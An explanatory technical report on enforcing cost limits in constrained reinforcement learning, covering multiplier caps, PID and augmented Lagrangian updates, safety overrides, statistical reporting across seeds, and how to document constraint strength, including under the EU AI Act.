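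Shmueli and Shperberg tried to determine whether a slow multiplier or a bad cost model was causing constraint violations. Their agents learn mostly inside a learned simulator that predicts reward and cost, while the multiplier is updated using costs measured in the real environment. On a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 5, agents trained with the learned multiplier ended with a cost 3.6 times too high. With the multiplier fixed at 1, all six runs met the limit with about the same reward, so the limit was feasible and the cost predictions were good enough to learn from. Runs with a multiplier step size ten times larger also met the limit, but with 25% less reward. These results suggest that the original multiplier rose too slowly.

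Fixing the multiplier at a high value can be a poor test of whether a constraint is feasible. In one battle between two teams of eight units, the limit was zero losses, and the cost counted units lost plus, if enemies remained at the end, surviving units. A multiplier of 1 reduced the average cost from 5.28 to 1.75 and raised the share of battles won from 63% to 97%. A multiplier of 5 gave the maximum cost of 8 and no wins, because the agents learned to avoid combat before they learned to fight. Someone who tried only the higher multiplier might have concluded that low losses were impossible.

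Biased cost estimates are harder to notice because the training logs can show the constraint as satisfied. In 17 of 18 runs, Shmueli and Shperberg found that the simulator predicted less cost than the agents incurred, by about a third in the two settings for which they give a figure. If a multiplier relied on such an estimate and the limit was 25, it would settle when the estimated cost was 25 and the true cost was about 37.5. The logs would show the product λ(J_C − d) as zero, and the violation would be visible only by running new episodes and measuring the raw cost.

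### Counting violations by seed and by episode

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes with a cost above the limit, and the violation magnitude is the average excess in those episodes. The paper counts training episodes, so its rate describes safety during learning, but the same formulas work for a finished policy. Stooke and colleagues instead add up the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit over all training updates, to measure total exposure during learning.

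A report needs both the average cost and the distribution of costs across episodes, because the violation rate and magnitude are not enough to determine whether an average limit holds. The policy from the first section, with a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten, meets an average limit of 25, yet its violation rate is 10% and its violation magnitude is 225. The average can also exceed the limit when most episodes are within it. In one set of racetrack runs, the average evaluation cost was 39.6, but only 22.7% of episodes cost more than 25.

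Confidence intervals should reflect variation between training seeds, because episodes from one trained policy share its faults. Suppose three policies, each trained from a different seed, break the limit in 2%, 3% and 40% of 100 episodes each. The average rate is 15%. Treating the 300 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 19%. An interval based on the three policies' rates extends 54 percentage points on either side of the average, so the experiment provides very little information about what a fourth training run would do.

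Solving this takes more seeds, not more evaluation episodes. For roughly normal data, the half-width of a 95% interval is 9 standard deviations with two seeds, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in its benchmark, where the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. It used ten seeds and evaluated each final policy on 128 episodes.

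Even when a confidence interval excludes zero, the size of the effect may be less certain than the interval suggests. On the hardest driving task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the new method reduced the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit from 31.6% to 19.4%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. When the researchers retrained the new method with the same configuration, the share differed by 8.2 points between the two sets of runs, and by 11.5 points on the four seeds they had in common. The new method may well reduce the share of these episodes, but the measured reduction of 12 points is about as large as the difference between two repetitions.

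Averages across seeds can also hide individual policies that break the limit. On one of Spoor and colleagues' running tasks, the gradient update had an average cost of 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1. The average meets the limit of 25, but if the costs are roughly normally distributed, about four in ten training runs exceed it. Results should report the worst seed separately, because people deploy one policy rather than an average of ten.

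Test results also depend on which policy from each run is evaluated. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a capped multiplier on a pendulum-balancing task. The best saved policies had a violation rate of 7.95%, while the final ones averaged 43.49% with a spread of 48.55 points across seeds. A spread that wide is possible only if most seeds were close to either 0% or 100%. Reporting only the best policies would have hidden both the higher average and the spread.

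Choosing a saved policy because it did well on a few episodes also makes those episodes a biased sample. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used ten episodes at a time to select one policy per seed, then evaluated each selected policy on 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method across ten seeds. It reports intervals across seeds, the overall share of safe episodes, the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst seed.

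Researchers should claim that a limit on an average holds only if the upper end of the confidence interval for that average is at or below the limit. An excess that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish compliance, since with two or three seeds almost nothing is significant. An agent that sits exactly at its limit will rarely pass this stricter test, so it helps to state an acceptable excess, such as 5%, before training.

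If a policy completes 1,000 independent test episodes without violating the constraint, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. With only 128 such episodes, the upper limit is 2.3%. Both limits apply only to the tested policy under the test conditions.

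## How to stabilise training and keep the constraint

Caps limit how far λ overshoots while the agent is still learning to lower its cost. Suppose the toy agent (return 20√c, limit 25) needs 50 updates to learn this, and its cost stays at 100 until then. With a step size of 0.01, λ climbs to 37.5, although 2 would be enough. The agent then becomes so cautious that its cost falls to 0.07 and its return to 5, and λ takes about 155 updates to come back down to 2.1. With a cap of 4, the recovery takes about 17 updates and the return never falls below 50.

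### The case for caps, and other remedies

If no policy can meet the limit, λ never comes down. The penalty eventually outweighs the reward and the agent stops doing its task, even if a slightly looser limit would have let it continue. Capping λ prevents this, but the policy still violates the limit. It is better to check first whether any policy can meet the limit, and to loosen the limit openly if none can.

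A multiplier that keeps growing doesn't prove that the limit is impossible to meet, though. Birgin, De Marchi and Mehlitz (2026) point out in *Elastically safeguarded augmented Lagrangian methods* that in non-convex problems the multipliers can diverge even while the solution converges to a feasible point. This happens in the toy problem at a limit of zero, where the cost approaches zero while λ grows forever. Their algorithm ends with either an approximate solution or a certificate of local infeasibility, which means roughly that no small change would reduce the violation, although a feasible solution may still exist further away.

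Noisy cost estimates are another reason for caps. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) describes the multiplier as a memory of past constraint pressure, and with small batches much of that memory is error. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, an average over 10 episodes is typically off by about 16, and an average over 100 by 5. A cap limits how far these errors can push λ, but larger batches or a smoothed cost estimate reduce the errors themselves.

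Large multipliers can also stop the policy from learning its task, as in the simulated battles where agents learned to avoid combat before they could fight. Starting λ at zero and dividing the objective by 1 + λ both help. Stooke and colleagues also train separate networks to predict reward and cost, because a single network that predicts reward minus λ times cost would be out of date whenever λ changed.

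### When a penalty is the right choice

A weighted sum sometimes describes what the designer wants better than a hard constraint does. Ramirez and colleagues give regularisers, soft preferences and proxy measures without a clear threshold as examples. If a robot should use less energy but no particular amount is unacceptable, any hard limit would be arbitrary.

Ramirez and colleagues also consider the argument that penalties are simpler and often good enough. In their timings, the Lagrangian method added 5.2% to the training time of a small classifier and 1.6% to that of a network required to have at least half its weights at zero. Finding an acceptable fixed penalty weight for a similar sparsity task took seven training runs. That comparison assumes that the Lagrangian run works the first time, and they acknowledge that it can oscillate and that the remedies have their own settings. These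 problems are reasons to improve the training method, not to relax a rule that must hold.

### A high cap with an alarm

If a strictly feasible policy is available, the designer can set the cap at about twice the certified bound on λ*. The program should raise an alarm when λ stays at the cap and the cost stays over the limit for, say, 20 updates. Since λ* can't be higher than a certified cap, an alarm there means that either the policy is optimising poorly or an assumption behind the certificate is false, and raising the cap may not help. Without a certificate, the program can double the cap after each alarm, up to a point at which someone checks whether the limit is feasible.

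A cap on a penalty weight is more useful when updates are multiplicative, because a weight that grows by 10% per update grows tenfold in about 24 updates. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) uses a multiplicative update for one of its two penalty weights and keeps that weight within a fixed range to prevent unbounded growth.

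These updates can also drive λ towards zero during a long run of compliant batches, even though the policy still needs the penalty. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) therefore adds a floor. In the Safe RLHF example, where λ took about 475 updates to recover from 0.05 to 1, a floor of 0.5 would cut the recovery to 25 updates.

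A floor is harmless in that paper's setting, where the violation can't be negative and must be zero. With an ordinary limit, a floor can make the agent too cautious. In the toy problem, for example, a floor of 3 would hold the cost at 11.1 and the return at 66.7.

### PID control

According to Stooke and colleagues, the oscillations come from the ordinary update rule itself. The multiplier is a running sum of violations, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it is often too high. Their PID (proportional-integral-derivative) update replaces it with

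λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is J_C − d, I is the running sum of Δ (kept at or above zero), and ∂ is the rise in J_C since the last update, or zero if J_C fell. The three K values are gains that the designer chooses.

Suppose I is 200, the gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.05, and the toy agent's cost jumps from 20 to 30. The integral term rises from 2 to 2.05. The proportional term adds 0.5 because the cost is 5 over the limit of 25, and the derivative term adds another 0.5 because the cost rose by 10, so λ is 3.05. If the cost then returns to 25, the proportional and derivative terms drop to zero and λ falls to 2.05.

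The proportional term responds immediately and damps oscillations. The derivative term resists increases in cost even when the cost is below the limit. Only the integral term can hold λ at 2 when the violation is zero, so a controller without it would leave a permanent violation.

Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. With a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, a proportional gain of 1 removed the oscillations that the ordinary update produced. A high integral gain of 0.1 also controlled the cost, but it made λ swing between extremes and reduced the return. Across four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for every integral gain below 0.1.

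The method adds little code. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) treats the model's update as a black box, so the controller needs only the measured violations. But the controller has three gains to tune, and tuning them badly can leave λ too low, as probably happened to the PID agent in Spoor and colleagues' Goal task.

### The augmented Lagrangian

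The augmented Lagrangian puts the fast response into the policy's objective instead of the multiplier update. For a single limit, the policy maximises

J_R − (1/(2ρ))·[((λ + ρ(J_C − d))+)² − λ²]

where ρ sets the strength of a quadratic penalty. The price of one more unit of cost is λ + ρ(J_C − d), or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore starts slightly below the limit, at d − λ/ρ, and gets steeper as the cost rises. After each round of policy training, the program updates the multiplier:

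λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(J_C − d))

With ρ = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the toy agent's cost is 40.7 in the first round, then 28.2, 25.8 and 25.2. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier would leave it at 40.7. With the ordinary Lagrangian and a step size of 0.1, the cost never settles and ends up jumping between about 11 and 39.

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) combined this method with PPO in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, APPO, increases the quadratic penalty when violations remain too large. They prove that a finite penalty strength is enough, but only for the approximate problem at each update, not for the whole of training. Near the optimum, the violation is about (λ* − λ)/ρ, so it shrinks as λ approaches λ* or ρ grows.

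APPO's average cost was within the limit on all eight simulated tasks, and its return was the highest among compliant methods, or tied for highest, on seven. The PID method also met every limit on average, but its return on one navigation task was 11.3, compared with 23.6 for APPO. The evidence on compliance is weaker than the averages suggest, because the upper end of APPO's 95% confidence interval for cost was above the limit on all eight tasks.

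The quadratic term can also help with limits on individual states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses it to compensate for the delayed response of a network that outputs a multiplier for each state.

### Why a cap is safer with a quadratic term

Classical optimisation programs also cap their multipliers, but without softening the constraint. ALGENCAN, a widely used solver, clips its multiplier estimates to a fixed range and strengthens the quadratic penalty whenever the violation hasn't shrunk enough. With λ capped at 1.5 in the toy problem, the violation falls from 3.7 at ρ = 0.1 to 0.5 at ρ = 1 and 0.05 at ρ = 10. *Convergence of the Safeguarded Augmented Lagrangian Method under the Polyak-Lojasiewicz constraint qualification* (2026) also uses bounded multipliers because they give better global convergence. If a reinforcement learning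 program copies the cap but leaves out the rising penalty, the cap softens the constraint and nothing corrects it.

If the cap is fixed below λ*, ρ must keep growing to compensate, and a very large ρ makes the objective hard to optimise. Birgin and colleagues let the cap grow as well. Each time ρ increases tenfold, their rule allows the cap to grow by a factor of up to about 3.2. Once the cap is well above λ*, it no longer interferes. In their experiments on a standard collection of optimisation problems, the growing cap had consistent practical benefits over a fixed one.

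### How PI control and the augmented Lagrangian are related

PI control, which is PID without the derivative term, is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) that the two methods produce the same sequence of models when the constraint is an equality, the proportional gain equals ρ and the starting values match. For inequalities such as a cost limit, the sequences can differ, but the methods have the same stable end points under standard conditions.

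This explains why damping solved the cosine problem, where the ordinary Lagrangian fails. With the limit sin x ≤ 0.5, the quadratic term makes the objective curve upward near the constrained optimum once ρ exceeds about 1.54. This holds only near the optimum, so it doesn't help a run that is already stuck at π/2. A larger gain damps oscillations more strongly, but one that is too large slows convergence.

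The equivalence holds only if the model takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. The toy agent re-optimises fully between updates, and with K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01 its cost keeps swinging between about 3 and 47, while with the augmented Lagrangian at ρ = 0.1 it settles. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian when there are several steps between updates. PPO normally takes many, so the theorem doesn't cover PID versions of PPO, although Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term still damped their oscillations.

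### A stricter limit in training than in use

A policy that is at its limit in training will often exceed it later, because costs vary between runs and, as Ramirez and colleagues note, meeting a constraint on training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data. Setting the training limit below the actual limit helps with both problems. If the final costs of different training runs have a standard deviation of 3, a training limit of 20 keeps about 95% of runs below an actual limit of 25. In the toy problem, this lowers the return from 100 to 89.4. If the training signal underestimates cost by a third, the training limit has to be 16.7, before adding any margin for random variation.

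Training with a stricter limit to create a margin can't fix a saturated multiplier, and it can cause saturation. Lowering the limit from 25 to 20 raises the required multiplier, λ*, from 2 to 2.24. A cap of 2.1 is high enough for a limit of 25 but too low for 20, so the cost stays at 22.7 and just over half of the intended margin is lost.

### Projection and bounded outputs

Some constraints can be enforced without a multiplier. If a motor's torque must stay below a maximum, the final layer of the network can map every output into the permitted range, or the program can project each action onto the nearest permitted one. Ramirez and colleagues recommend such methods when the set of permitted solutions has a simple structure. With these methods, training that starts from a feasible point stays feasible.

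A limit on average cost can rarely be enforced by restricting individual actions. The program can clip a torque because it can check the torque before the robot acts, but it has to run or simulate a policy to measure the policy's average number of collisions. Restricting actions also prevents collisions only if it is clear which actions cause them.

### Overriding unsafe actions

An override replaces any action that a safety test predicts would be unsafe. *Learning When to Act*, published in May 2026, compares this with a capped multiplier. Its agents keep a system balanced by choosing a control input and how long to hold it before the next measurement. Longer intervals need less communication and earn more reward.

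Before each action, a linear model predicts the system's angle at the end of the interval. If the predicted angle exceeds a threshold (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), the override switches to the shortest interval and a stabilising controller designed in advance. The multiplier method uses the same test as its cost signal but lets the action go ahead. The table gives the average interval for the best saved policies and the share of steps on which the actual angle exceeded the threshold.

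| System | Interval with override | Interval with multiplier | Violations with multiplier, best policy | Violations with multiplier, final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 43.49% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.40% | 59.35% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 0.302 s | 0.312 s | 0.00% | 0.00% |

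The paper reports that the override had zero violations on every system, "by construction". It also didn't reduce performance. On the first three systems, the multiplier method's intervals were 21% to 52% shorter. The low violation rates for the pole on a cart are misleading because an episode ends at the same 12-degree angle that counts as a violation, so violations can't accumulate. Many episodes with the final policies ended early.

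The experiment is weaker evidence against multipliers in general. The paper gives no value for the multiplier's cap, λ_max, so readers can't tell whether it was high enough. The override agents also lost 100 points of reward each time the override acted. With the stated step size of 0.01 and a violation budget of 1% of steps, a multiplier would need about 29,000 updates at a steady 35% violation rate to reach a penalty of 100. The learning algorithm may also matter, because the multiplier matched the override on the three-dimensional drone, where the researchers used a different algorithm, but they did only one training run there.

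### What an override assumes

The override is only as good as its model, its safety test and its backup controller. The paper's proof covers a linear model near a known balance point and a backup controller that doesn't hit the motors' limits. Under those conditions, each use of the backup never increases a combined measure of how far the system is from balance. The angle itself can still rise temporarily, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the zero violations in the results. A separate result for the true, nonlinear pendulum covers continuous control within a distance of 0.116 from balance, while the safety threshold is 0.15 radians. (The researchers consider the 0.116 very conservative.)

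The proof does not hold for the three-dimensional drone, because the backup controller is unstable at the shortest interval the experiment allows. The override never had to act in the main test, so the zero violations show that the agent learned to stay within the threshold, but they don't show that the backup works.

Errors in the model also reduce performance. When the pendulum had only 70% of its assumed mass, the override acted on 30% of steps and the average interval fell from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. A constant push equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum torque raised the share to 89% and cut the interval to 0.079 seconds. Every episode still finished safely. Training with randomly varied masses removed the need for overrides on the lighter pendulum, so the policy is worth improving as well as the override.

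### Choosing a method

A designer can choose among these methods by answering four questions in order.

1. Is the rule a requirement? If enough extra return would justify breaking it, a penalty is appropriate and there is no need for a limit. If no return would, the rule needs a constraint.
2. Can the agent meet it? Training on cost alone, or testing a known safe controller, should produce at least one policy within the limit. If neither does, the designer should change the limit, the task or the equipment before training for reward.
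3. Does the rule apply to each action or on average? For an average, a sensible default is the ordinary multiplier with a high cap, an alarm and a stricter training limit. If it oscillates, PI control is the smallest change, and the augmented Lagrangian is safer when the policy takes many steps between updates. A rule about each action needs projection, bounded outputs or an override, because a multiplier on average cost can't prevent a single violation.
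4. Is there a safe fallback? An override needs a backup controller that works from every state in which the safety test might call it, and a test that acts early enough. If the designer has both, the agent can learn freely within them. If not, multipliers for individual states may make violations rarer, but the agent shouldn't operate where one violation would be unacceptable.

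## How to document the strength of a constraint

After choosing and testing a method, a team has to describe the result to people who will never read the code. The sentence "we trained with a cost limit of 25" is true whether the run ended at a cost of 25 or 44.4.

### How a cap can relax a limit unnoticed

Ramirez and colleagues use a fairness rule to show how a requirement can weaken without anyone announcing it. A classifier has to keep the gap between groups at zero, but training only penalises the gap. The designer lowers the penalty weight, accuracy improves, and the designer's paper reports the accuracy. Nobody has to raise the permitted gap, which would be a visible change. Similarly, a language model that should never give unsafe answers may end up giving a few because this makes it slightly more helpful, although nobody stated that trade-off.

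Their criticism exempts penalties on the violation, such as the hinge that a capped multiplier produces. The exemption makes sense if the hinge is strong enough to be exact. If it's too weak, the accountability argument seems to apply to the cap too. In the toy problem (return 20√c, limit 25), lowering the cap from 4 to 1.5 raises the cost from 25 to 44.4 and the return from 100 to 133.3. Raising the limit from 25 to 44.4 would produce the same policy. A reviewer would see the new limit in the paper and could object to it, but the new cap may appear only in a settings file.

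A cap on the multiplier is easy to overlook in a training command because it would look like one more routine number. In a guide to writing reproducible research code, Sinha and Forde show a typical command that sets the batch size, the learning rate, the dropout rate and at least seven other options.

Capping the multiplier is better for accountability than a fixed weighted sum in one respect, because the method still has a stated limit of 25 that anyone who measures the final cost can compare it with. If a paper gives the limit but omits the final cost, readers tend to take the limit as the result. Designers who cap a multiplier probably just want stable training, so a standard place to record the cap would help.

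### A one-page record

The record below has ten entries. The last column gives their values for the toy problem with a cap of 1.5, a step size of 0.01 and 100 updates.

| Entry | What to write | Toy problem with a cap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The rule in ordinary words | The average cost of an episode must not exceed 25, whatever the return |
| Quantity | The raw cost, and what the average covers | Expected cost of one episode, without discounting |
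| Limit | The actual limit, and the training limit if it differs | 25 for both |
| Enforcement | The method, optimiser, step size and number of updates | Multiplier λ starting at 0, plain updates, step size 0.01, 100 updates |
| Safeguards | Every bound, schedule, clip and normalisation, with values | Cap of 1.5 on λ; the step size implies a ceiling of 75; no schedules, clips or normalisation |
| Reason for the cap | A certified bound on λ*, or a comparison of caps | None; the safe policy c = 0 certifies only that λ* is at most 4.2 |
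| Time at the cap | Share of all updates and of the last tenth, with the average violation | 98 of 100 updates and all of the last ten, with an average violation of 19.4 |
| Final result | Cost, violation and return for each seed | Cost 44.4, violation 19.4, return 133.3 (one run, because nothing is random) |
| Tests | The change made and the resulting cost | Rewards × 1.5: 100. Limit of 16: 44.4. Cap of 3: 25 |
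| Permitted claim | The strongest statement that the other entries support | "The policy exceeds the cost limit of 25 by 19.4. Training penalised each unit over the limit by 1.5 units of return." |

The designer could have checked the reason for the cap without extra training, because the bound of 4.2 follows from the capped run's score of 104.2 and the safe policy's margin of 25. The cap of 1.5 is far below that bound, so nothing guarantees that it is high enough.

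Even a reader who has never heard of multipliers can spot a mismatch from the first three entries. For Safe RLHF they would read roughly "no harmful answers", "average harm score over a mix of prompts" and "0". These make it fairly clear that a harmful answer could be allowed if enough of the others were very safe.

Writing "none" under safeguards gives readers useful information. Half of the 22 published methods and library versions counted were classed as having an unclear multiplier range, and one line about the upper bound would have settled each case. The values should come from the running program, because a settings file may omit some, as the one in GoodEureka's report omitted the cap.

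The time λ spends at its cap can mislead unless the violation is reported with it. The toy agent, for example, needs 50 updates to learn how to lower its cost. With a cap of 4, λ reaches the cap after six updates and stays there for the other 44, yet the agent later settles at the limit. The record therefore also covers the last tenth of training.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

"The policy satisfies the safety constraint" is a natural sentence for an abstract. It leaves open whether the limit applies to an average or to every step, and whether the claim rests on a measurement or on a theorem. For the toy problem, the evidence supports different wording at different caps:

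| Cap | Cost | Cost with rewards × 1.5 | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44.4 | 100 | "The policy's average cost is 44.4, which is above the limit of 25." |
| 2 | 25 | 56.25 | "The policy's average cost is 25, which meets the limit. The penalty has no margin and would be too weak if rewards were larger." |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | "Training enforced an average cost limit of 25 on this task, and still did so when we multiplied the rewards by 1.5." |

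Measured costs are enough to support a claim about a policy, but a claim about the training method, such as "training enforces the limit", also requires the tests. With a cap of 2, the policy is within the limit but the method would fail on a slightly different task, so only a claim about the policy is justified.

The wording should also reflect random variation. "The method satisfies the constraint" would be too strong for the running task where Spoor and colleagues' gradient update had an average cost of 22.3. If the printed standard deviation of 15.1 is across the ten seeds, the evidence supports something like "Across ten training runs, the average cost was 22.3 (95% interval 11.5 to 33.1), against a limit of 25. Some individual runs probably exceed the limit."

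A claim that rests on a theorem should be reported with the theorem's conditions. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) converts a limit on total cost into limits for individual states. Its abstract describes a method that maximises returns while "ensuring that the constraints are satisfied at every step", but the theorem behind this assumes that training starts within the limit and that each update is small. For the theorem to apply to the paper's running-robot task, with 200 steps per episode and a limit of 50, an update may shift at most 0.06% of the action probability in any state, even if the current policy has no cost.

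Their experiments start from random policies, so the first condition may not hold. They acknowledge in the discussion that the cost exceeded the limit early in training on some tasks. A more accurate summary would be: "If training starts within the limit and the updates are small enough, later policies stay within it. In our experiments, which started from random policies, the cost exceeded the limit early in training on two tasks, and in some runs of one task it never came back within the limit."

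### What research checklists cover

McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) has items for all hyper-parameters used, the range the researchers considered, and how they chose the values. A cap is a hyper-parameter, so a careful author would list it. The checklist also has items for assumptions, the number of training runs, and the mean and variation of the results. It has no items for the limit, whether the trained policies met it, or whether the code satisfies a theorem's assumptions.

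Satija and colleagues completed an earlier version of the checklist, written by Pineau, and their paper shows that a completed checklist can still leave details of a constraint hard to find. They trained with two versions of each limit, the stated one and one that was 20% stricter, and used whichever worked better. For the running robot this was the stricter one, so the limit in force was 40 instead of 50. A reader can learn this only by combining two separate passages in the appendix. The change made training safer in this case, but a looser limit reported the same way would have been just as easy to miss.

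They also found that, for one combination of task and algorithm, some runs got stuck in unsafe behaviour while others ended with a good policy within the limit. The checklist's mean and error bars describe neither group, but a list of the ten final costs would show how many runs ended each way.

Two other checklists come somewhat closer. The REFORMS checklist from Princeton University requires researchers to give the loss function and to justify the range of hyper-parameters they tried. That would reveal a cap if they wrote out the objective they actually trained on, but they could easily print the standard Lagrangian instead. The *Paper Checklist* (2026) from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires claims to match the theoretical and experimental results. A reviewer could use it to challenge an overstated safety claim, but only after finding out about the cap.

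### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation. Annex IV covers high-risk AI systems, and Annex XI covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chat assistants.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider of a high-risk system to explain its key design choices, including "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much the parameters matter. The provider must also describe trade-offs made in meeting the Act's requirements, justify its performance metrics, and keep test logs and signed test reports. Several of these requirements arguably cover a cap that determines how much violation training tolerates. The annex also requires a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime, which could reveal that someone had lowered the cap between versions.

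However, none of these items mentions limits or penalties. A provider could write that its system maximises return subject to an average cost of at most 25. This describes the intended design, and no item specifically requires the provider to add that the multiplier stopped at 1.5.

*Annex XI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has nearly the same wording on design choices and optimisation, but no item on trade-offs or signed test reports. Providers of especially capable models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk to the whole EU market or society, must also include their evaluation results and, where applicable, describe adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning. A developer who used Safe RLHF could report the harm limit and the multiplier's range there, but the annex doesn't require that level of detail.

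| Entry in the record | Reproducibility checklist | Annex IV | Annex XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit and measured quantity | Definition of the reported measure | Metrics and why they are appropriate | Evaluation criteria and metrics, for systemic-risk models |
| Cap and other safeguards | All hyper-parameters | Relevance of the parameters | Relevance of the parameters, as applicable |
| Reason for the cap | How the authors chose settings | Rationale for key design choices | Rationale for key design choices |
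| Time at the cap | No item | No item | No item |
| Final violations by seed | Mean and variation | Test logs and reports | Evaluation results, for systemic-risk models |
| Tests of enforcement | No item | General testing procedures | General evaluation, for systemic-risk models |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models released earlier. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a company generally places a model on the market when it sells its own product with the model built in. A company that uses its model only in its own chatbot therefore still has these duties.

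The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were all due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

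Much of the research on constrained training involves robots, and Annex IV will probably not apply directly to most of them. The 2026 regulation exempts machinery from direct application of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and these should reflect the Act's own requirements, including the one on documentation. Annex IV is even less likely to apply to experiments in simulation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers, wherever they are based, who put systems into service or place systems or models on the EU market.

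The public doesn't automatically see any of this documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Documentation for high-risk systems is for national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests. If a company reports the limit but omits both the cap and the final cost, its answer might well count as incomplete.

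The European Union regulation also requires the Commission to create a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. One line on that form could record the limit, any cap on the penalty and the measured cost, and an inspector could use it to decide whether to ask for the full record.
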